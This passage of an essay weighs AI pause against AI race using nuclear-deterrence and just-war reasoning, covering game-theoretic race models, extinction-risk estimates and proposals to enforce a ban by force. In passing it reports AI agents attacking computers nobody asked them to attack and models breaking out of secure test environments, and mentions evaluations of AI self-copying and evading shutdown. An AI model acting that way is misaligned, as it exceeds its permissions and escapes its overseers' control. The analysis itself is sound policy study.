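Kavka meant his rule for governments that lack such figures, and McMahan's main reply was that the rule may then give no answer. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination under disarmament, as it is in the example (2% against 5%). But this doesn't show that deterrence has the lower total risk, because each policy also carries a risk of the other disaster. Kavka also needed war under disarmament to be at least as likely as domination under deterrence. In the example it is less likely (0.5% against 1%), so someone who knew only the order of the four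 probabilities could not tell which policy had the lower total.

Suppose the risks under deterrence were 4% for war and 3% for domination, while those under disarmament stayed the same. The four probabilities would keep the same order, but the total for deterrence would be 7%, so Kavka's rule would favour disarmament.

McMahan thought this order was realistic. War would be very unlikely once one side had disarmed, and supporters of deterrence themselves warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal might let the Soviets force a surrender.

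Kavka conceded that if deterrence was likely to end in war, avoiding every disaster was a "rather forlorn hope" and limiting the damage mattered more. McMahan conceded that if disarming made domination almost certain, keeping the deterrent might be rational even when his own sixth step favoured disarming. A policy that makes one disaster nearly certain leaves almost no chance of avoiding both.

### Disasters on both sides of the AI debate

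People who want to stop AI and people who want to race ahead both say the other side's policy could end in disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and want a worldwide ban. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump has rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears both outcomes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI either gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

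Both fears are existential, but the first is mainly about the loss of humanity and the second about the loss of free political communities. Showing that one of these losses would be terrible does not settle the choice, just as the horror of nuclear war did not settle the choice between deterrence and disarmament.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, may appeal to a cautious government, but it can't rank options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. If racing could end in extinction and the worst result of pausing was foreign domination, a government following maximin would pause, whether the chance of extinction was 30% or one in a billion. But a pause might also end in extinction, because a less careful rival might build the same system. Once the government counts that possibility, the worst outcomes are equal. Comparing the next-worst outcomes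 doesn't help, since a country could also be dominated after racing and losing. The government's choice under maximin therefore depends on which remote possibilities it leaves out.

The precautionary principle, on which Druzin and colleagues relied, has a similar problem. It can support either pausing to guard against extinction or racing to guard against domination, and it provides no way to choose between them. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) discusses Peterson's attempt to state the principle more precisely. He concluded that the versions he examined were incoherent as decision rules.

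People can be cautious without ignoring probabilities by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes. In the nuclear example, someone who thinks war is twice as bad as domination, but counts it as three times as bad to be safe, would switch from deterrence to disarmament, because disarmament would then have the lower expected loss (0.065 against 0.07). The same caution supports an AI pause only to the extent that it makes extinction less likely.

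### A race that the size of the catastrophe does not slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the severity of a possible catastrophe will not make rivals hold back in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. In the paper's model, first circulated in December 2025, two rivals each decide when to deploy a system. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the system goes wrong, both suffer the same ruin.

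A simplified version, without the timing, shows how the argument works. Let *V* be the winner's prize, *S* what the loser gets, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *D* the loss that each side then suffers. A player who deploys first can expect:

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

A player who waits while the rival deploys can expect:

(1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

The term *pD* is the same in both, so it cancels out when the player compares them. Deploying first is better by (1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*), whatever the size of *D*.

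Suppose the prize is 100, the loser gets nothing and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Being first is worth 90 more than coming second, whatever the value of *D*. If *D* is 500, deploying has an expected value of 40. If *D* is 2,000, it has an expected value of −110, and both players would be better off if nobody deployed. Each still deploys, because waiting while the other deploys would leave it with −200. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

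Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both players, a total of 2*D*. If *D* is 500, the expected liability would be 100, more than the 90 gained by being first. The second is to make the winner share the prize. If both players got 50, neither would gain by hurrying. A weakness of liability is that nobody can sue after an extinction. Tan answers that the same failures could cause smaller disasters, for which companies would have to pay, so the threat of liability could still make them more careful.

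The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting gave a 30% chance that the rival would wait too, a player with the same figures should wait whenever *D* exceeded 3,000, so the decision would depend heavily on the severity of the catastrophe. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to race. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

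The result also assumes that both developers are equally dangerous. If a careful developer's system has a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's has 15%, a larger *D* gives the careful developer a stronger reason to deploy first. This is the most serious argument for racing, but each developer can believe that it is the careful one. Racing may also make the careful developer less careful. If its risk rose to 20%, it should let the rival deploy first whenever *D* exceeded 1,600.

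Tan predicts how self-interested rivals will behave, and he regards the outcome as a failure that policy should correct. His model does not justify racing. Each rival can argue that its own deployment adds no danger because the other would have deployed anyway, but if both act on this argument, they will cause a catastrophe for which neither accepts responsibility.

Tan also expects that smaller disasters will not slow the race. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Their support is some evidence against Tan, though they gave up little by offering it at the time. Governments behaved more as Tan would predict. Trump rejected the proposal, and Romero reports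 that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

### What a pause would cost

Waiting also leads to more deaths if AI would cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

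His simplest calculation considers only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit is much lower if the medical hopes are exaggerated. If AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

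Even with 1,400 years at stake, a higher average alone does not justify the gamble. The same reasoning would justify a policy certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would then be 42. That policy would be an atrocity even if a lottery gave everyone the same odds of surviving. The gamble also differs from surgery because a patient consents, while a company that launches superintelligence endangers people who have refused. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

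Bostrom's more detailed models compare launching now with launching later. If safety research progresses steadily, waiting lowers the risk, but people die in the meantime. For most of the starting risks and rates of progress he considers, the best delay is at most a few years. A long wait isn't worthwhile when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

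He thinks the most valuable time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system, and he expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year. He also prefers a policy that responds to test results over a fixed launch date. Amodei similarly says he opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

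But the models overstate how many people would die because of a short delay. They use a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which is 200 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. So even if AI would have prevented every death from its first day, a one-year pause would lose about 62 million lives. If we count only people alive today, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points would be expected to save as many lives as it loses.

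The comparison should also include the risk of domination. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, which saves 160 million lives in expectation, or 98 million after subtracting 62 million for the delay. If the pause also made it 5 points more likely that an authoritarian state would dominate the world, domination would have to be as bad as almost 2 billion deaths to cancel the gain. If that state was also more likely to lose control of its AI, the pause would reduce extinction risk by less than 2 points.

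A pause might concentrate power at home as well. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater danger of a coup. Enforcing the pause might require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterward might be more sudden and dangerous. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that racing is safer, since a race also gives the winner enormous power.

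Bostrom cautions that he is not recommending a particular policy. In a note posted with the paper, he says he set aside reducing existential risk for its own sake, which would also need to be considered. Giving weight to future generations would generally favour a longer wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent".

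### Slowing down instead of stopping

McMahan's third option, a minimal deterrent, has a rough counterpart in Amodei's proposal to slow AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denies that building AI is like throwing dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the laws he proposed that November for companies developing the most advanced models:

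- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would have access to each company similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
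- Regulators would hold back models that passed set levels of capability without equivalent improvements in safety.

Amodei still opposes a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. If Amodei's main worry is authoritarian states, a pause that also bound them would address it. If he would still refuse, he must think the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk, so his case depends on AI being safe enough. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be.

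Other critics think the measures are far too weak. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. The comparison fits the proposed law less well, because its waiting period is at least four times as long. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

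Industry's objections are mostly about power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the complaint of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI. Le Pogam also fears that established companies would write the rules to keep others out. Diario TI notes that the law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers that fear. But an agency able to block any model would still be very powerful.

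In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries instead about Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. Amodei also says self-regulation is not enough, so Karpf's argument counts more against relying on Anthropic's voluntary measures than against the proposed law.

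Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes slowing the release of new models but not their development, much as drug companies test a medicine before selling it. This would protect customers, but it would do little about a model that causes harm during testing or that, before its release, helps build a more dangerous successor. Amodei intends his waiting period to address the second danger.

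McMahan saw another advantage in a middle policy. If the United States cut its arsenal to a minimal deterrent, the Soviet response would help show whether it was safe to disarm completely. A short delay in AI development could similarly test rivals while putting little at risk. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the others keep going, Anthropic will lose some of its lead but will have learned that voluntary restraint is not enough. If they slow down too, there will be less reason to assume that a rival will deploy anyway.

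### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If deterrence works, it is because each side expects to suffer for attacking. A country that builds advanced AI first may give its rivals a reason to hurry rather than stop. Governments also keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent in the hope of never firing them, but companies build AI to use it. Winning the AI race could therefore lead to catastrophe, whereas a nuclear war would mean that deterrence had failed.

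McMahan could also treat the status quo as the good outcome. For Bostrom, the status quo includes 62 million deaths a year, some of which AI might prevent. Delaying AI might therefore delay a cure for cancer, which nuclear disarmament would not have done. But waiting can also make an AI system safer to deploy, while no research would have made it safe to fire a nuclear arsenal at cities.

The rankings Kavka relied on are also harder to establish for AI. Few people doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, or that disarming would raise the risk of domination. People who study AI disagree about whether it could cause extinction, and about whether a pause by one country would raise or lower that risk.

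With AI, it is also less certain which of the two disasters is worse. McMahan considered domination much the lesser evil partly because he did not expect the Soviet empire to last forever. A government with superintelligent AI might prevent every revolt and stay in power indefinitely, which could make domination an existential risk too. Domination might still be better than extinction, but perhaps not by enough to justify accepting a much higher chance of domination.

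## Whether the danger makes the measure necessary

A government that has decided which disaster it fears most still has to choose how to respond. People often skip this part of the argument and treat a particular measure as justified once they have shown that the danger is terrible or inevitable.

### Whether disaster is inevitable

During the Cold War, some people argued that nuclear war was bound to happen eventually, so a country should give up its weapons even if no other country did. In 1960 the writer C.P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty. He was wrong about the decade, but there is some real mathematics behind the idea. If the chance of war is *p* in every period, and one period has no effect on the next, the chance of at least one war in *n* periods is:

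1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For any *p* above zero, this probability gets as close to 100% as you like if *n* is large enough. For example, someone who tosses a coin ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting heads at least once.

Before criticizing the argument, Nye says that a 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87%, because 8,000 years contains 200 forty-year periods and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.87. Reaching 99% would take about 18,300 years.

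Nye objects that nuclear risks are not independent. He compares them to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Nye thinks war was less likely in 1963 because the crisis had taught or frightened the leaders on both sides.

The formula can allow for this. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chance of war in each period, given that there has been no war before it. The chance of war by period *n* is then:

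1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Whether the cumulative chance of war approaches 100% depends on how fast the risk falls. If the risk is 1% in the first period and halves each period after that, the total over all time is just under 2%, so there will probably never be a war even though the risk never reaches zero. If the risk falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second period, a third of 1% in the third and so on, war is certain eventually. But the cumulative chance would take roughly 10³⁰ periods to reach even 50%, so that certainty has no practical importance.

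People can also underestimate a danger. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, a run of successful flights made NASA officials increasingly relaxed about small design flaws. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, gives this example and thinks years without a nuclear war encourage the same complacency. He also defends the inevitability argument against Nye, saying it makes no difference that people partly control the risk. If a city has ten murders a year, somebody will be murdered there in the next decade unless something changes drastically.

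Rendall thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in 100 than to one in a million, so humanity can't count on having thousands of years to solve the problem. At one in 100, the chance of war passes 50% after 69 years. But in orders of magnitude, one in 5,000 is also closer to one in 100 than to one in a million, and at that rate the chance of war over a century is only 2%.

Rendall also says that disaster is certain only if states don't change course. So he and Nye agree that governments have to keep reducing the risk, and disagree mainly about how likely governments are to do it. Rendall recommends research on lasting peace and on forms of deterrence that would limit a nuclear winter. He doesn't conclude that any country should disarm alone, which Nye warns could embolden an aggressor and leave the country "both red and dead", meaning conquered and bombed.

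Even when disaster is certain in the long run, some policies are much better than others. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the average wait for a war is 100 years. At 0.1% it is 1,000 years, which gives people ten times as long to find something better. Someone who looks only at the eventual outcome would have no reason to prefer the lower risk.

### What the measure changes

A 10% chance that AI will kill everyone amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. A measure that lowered the risk to 9.9% would reduce the expected loss to 792 million, so its expected benefit is 8 million lives. Proportionality requires comparing the harm of the measure with those 8 million. A measure that killed 20 million people would take 12 million more lives than it was expected to save, even though 20 million is small compared with 800 million.

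A remaining risk of 9.9% is not a reason to dismiss the measure. Saving 8 million lives would be worth a great deal of money and inconvenience.

Estimates of the benefit also have to account for the chance that the measure makes things worse. Suppose a ban on advanced AI has a 20% chance of working, which would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, and a 10% chance of driving the research to more careless developers, which would raise the risk to 13%. Otherwise it makes no difference. On average, the ban lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points (0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 3), which again saves 8 million lives. If the chance of backfiring were 14%, the ban would on average cause 1.6 million more deaths. Counting future generations would not justify the ban, because it would increase the expected harm from backfiring as well as the expected benefit from success.

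Necessity, the requirement that no less harmful means would do, can further reduce the benefit that counts in a measure's favor. Suppose compulsory safety testing would lower the risk from 10% to 9.92% and harm almost nobody, while the ban would lower it to 9.9% but cause 3 million deaths by delaying new medicines. The ban would prevent more deaths than it causes if the only alternative were doing nothing, but it would prevent only 1.6 million more deaths than testing while causing 3 million. Someone who defends the ban by saying "we have to do something" has compared it only with doing nothing.

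### A reasonable prospect of success

Nye says that when the benefit of an act depends on a long chain of uncertain events, people should expect the unexpected and "require a reasonable prospect of success before acting". He considers failing to check culpable negligence. Just-war theory sets a similar requirement for starting a war.

A national ban on advanced AI might prevent extinction only if the legislature passes it, companies obey it, rival countries adopt something similar, nobody builds the technology in secret, researchers use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe, and developers later apply what the researchers learned. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the plan has a 26% chance of working. At 60% for each step, it has less than a 5% chance. Somebody who is slightly too hopeful about every step can therefore be badly wrong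 about the plan. But success at one step can also make later steps more likely, since a rival might be much more willing to accept a ban once another country has passed one. A critic who ignores this will underestimate the plan's chance of working.

The requirement seems to conflict with expected value, because even a 5% chance of removing a 10% risk of extinction would save 40 million lives on average. I don't think it should rule out measures that are unlikely to work but harm nobody, since it would be silly to refuse to fund safety research because most of it will probably fail. The requirement makes more sense for measures that are certain to hurt people and will help only if everything goes right. Estimates for such plans are easy to get wrong, and the people making the estimates often want the plan to go ahead.

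Racing to build AI first also has to meet this standard. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed with him. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

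Racing can prevent a disaster only if Anthropic wins, stays careful while hurrying, and then controls what it has built. According to Hubinger, it doesn't yet know how to do the third. A defender can reply that no other company knows either, and that the leading company is in the best position to find out. But that reply needs evidence about what rivals would do in Anthropic's place.

### Estimates of extinction risk from AI

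The 10% in these examples is close to what many people in the industry believe. In the same post, Hubinger said AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. This was a personal opinion, and he showed no calculation. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he added that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

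Hubinger's 10% is for a decade, whereas Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI is for a century. If the risk were constant, 10% a decade would compound to about 65% over a century. Hubinger may well not think the risk is constant, since he fears one particular development, but the two estimates are still very different.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects figures from others, which range widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Amodei 10% to 25%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hinton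 told CNN that people who give such numbers are "really just making a wild guess".

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

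The answers depend on the wording. Nolan notes that in a similar survey in 2022 the typical answer was 5% for AI in general but 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI. Yet extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the median audience member chose the range of 40% to 60% in answer to nearly the same question. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most.

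Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeated what people had written, including the published surveys. The models' agreement therefore adds very little evidence.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Estimates for extinction should be lower, because most catastrophes of that kind would leave survivors.

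In an earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk to read and argue for many hours. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

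That record does not settle who is right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. But across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest.

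A different method is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used this method to reach a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That statement may be true, but it is a poor guide to decisions. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise thinks it is 50%, faces an overall risk of about 5%, which is the figure that matters for choosing between policies.

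### Whether decisions should use these numbers

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, objects that such estimates present uncertainty as risk. Risk has known odds, as in gambling, but there are no past cases from which to work out the odds of extinction from AI. Gunitsky thinks that treating the percentages like lottery odds creates an "illusion of precision". He accepts that the danger may be real, and that people can give a number if everyone understands that it expresses their confidence. Some AI researchers already use the numbers this way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

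The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Some policies, such as preparing for pandemics, pass that test, and nobody needs an estimate of extinction risk to support them. But requiring every policy to pass it amounts to treating that risk as about zero. This would rule out a measure with modest burdens that would save millions of lives if the risk were 5%. A government that lets development continue because nobody knows the risk is also making a choice, which is reasonable only if the risk is fairly low. Uncertainty doesn't favour drastic action either, since its effects are uncertain too.

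Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies the risk of nuclear war, thinks that estimates of the risk can be useful even if they are accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100. If nuclear deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, about the same as the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, people could accept the risk. If the chance were 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war.

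How accurately a government needs to estimate the risk depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a measure would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI, however large that risk is. The table treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies, although some also cover other outcomes.

| Estimate | Risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.12% | 96,000 |
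| Median AI researcher in 2023 | 5% | 4 million |
| Hubinger's minimum | 10% | 8 million |
| Concerned group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues | 20% | 16 million |

On a simple count of lives, a measure that killed 10,000 people would be worthwhile on every estimate, and one that killed 1 million would be worthwhile on all but the sceptics' estimate. A measure that killed 10 million would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 12.5%, and only the highest estimate is. Gunitsky's objection therefore does little to weaken the case for precautions that do little harm. It greatly weakens the case for measures that would kill millions, because justifying them requires a more accurate estimate of the risk than anyone has.

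### What evidence would move the estimates

The same evidence will affect people differently depending on what they already believe. Suppose researchers find something three times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should raise it to 43%, while someone who had put it at 0.12% should raise it only to 0.36%. To bring the second person up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

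Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the most important was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find evidence that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Evaluators can also test whether systems are getting better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and evading oversight. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report said current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

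Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, pointed to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI models broke out of secure test environments. These incidents are good evidence that developers don't fully control their systems, but much weaker evidence that such systems could kill everyone. Marks also said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If researchers found a method that kept working as systems became more capable, Hubinger and others would have a strong reason to lower their estimates.

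The speed of AI progress also matters. A forecaster who agrees with the institute's median expert, and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, should put the chance of catastrophe at 6%. Clear evidence of rapid progress should raise that to 10%. The median expert also gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The response to such a disaster would be informative, because forecasters disagree about whether governments would react in time to prevent something much worse.

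Evidence about what a particular measure would achieve is harder to find. The forecasters who gave the 2% risk for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress did not have to assume that any government had forced the pace down, so we can't conclude from the difference that a forced slowdown would cut the risk by 8 percentage points. A forced slowdown would also delay the benefits of rapid progress, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* says could include a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

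## Using force to stop AI development

Governments can slow their own companies down with laws and fines, but these don't apply to companies in other countries. Some people who want to stop AI therefore think states should be ready to use military force. The just-war criteria apply literally to their proposals.

### What people have proposed

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that this was far too little. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power for training as methods improved.

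He also said how other countries should respond if a country outside the agreement built a cluster. They should fear a war with it less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). He said diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction from AI had priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

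Some critics accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes, which he had not done. *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* collects his replies, in which he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips from 2024, under treaties backed by the threat of bombing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes them saying a coalition should destroy rogue data centers with "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war.

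*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the institute that Yudkowsky founded, contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a country or group if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions could include military attacks on AI hardware, even if the target had not signed the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government.

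Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that expects this will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and that physical attacks on data centers would probably be unnecessary.

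### Whether building AI is a wrong that permits force

A state may normally go to war only in response to a serious wrong. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on it. But a company that trains an AI model isn't attacking anyone and usually hopes to make something useful.

Recklessness is a better basis. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats wrongs his neighbours even if he means no harm, and they may stop him. A company that builds a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone likewise wrongs 8 billion people, few of whom have agreed to the risk. On McMahan's view, the builders could be liable to defensive harm because they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Their liability would presumably be weaker if they had good reason to think the system was safe.

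Even a much smaller risk can be wrong to impose. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that physicists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of this at three in a million. A 0.1% risk is more than 300 times Compton's limit.

Not every wrong permits war, though. Countries with nuclear weapons also endanger everyone, but few people think this entitles other countries to bomb their missile silos. If AI were nearly certain to cause extinction, a defender of force could fairly answer that it was far more dangerous than any nuclear arsenal. That answer is weaker if the probability of extinction is 10%, and at 0.1% it is hard to see why countries may attack data centers but not missile silos.

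Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how people manage other risks, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller dangers. The comparison supports strict rules for AI companies more than it supports military enforcement, because governments don't usually attack foreign power stations over poor safety standards.

MAIM also covers cases in which the AI stays under control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival in control of a superintelligence would threaten other states' survival. The stakes here are the loss of political communities, not of humanity, and the rival may never commit the wrong that force is meant to prevent.

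### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

A pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. Just-war writers have generally been much more willing to accept pre-emption, because almost any government could try to justify a preventive attack by pointing to a rival whose growing power it fears.

The draft treaty calls the attacks it allows pre-emptive, but many of them would be preventive. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many, and the model did not endanger humanity.

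The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because the amount needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. A cautious limit is sensible for deciding which projects to inspect, but crossing it is poor evidence that a catastrophe is near. The draft partly accounts for this by requiring evidence that the builder is aiming at superintelligence.

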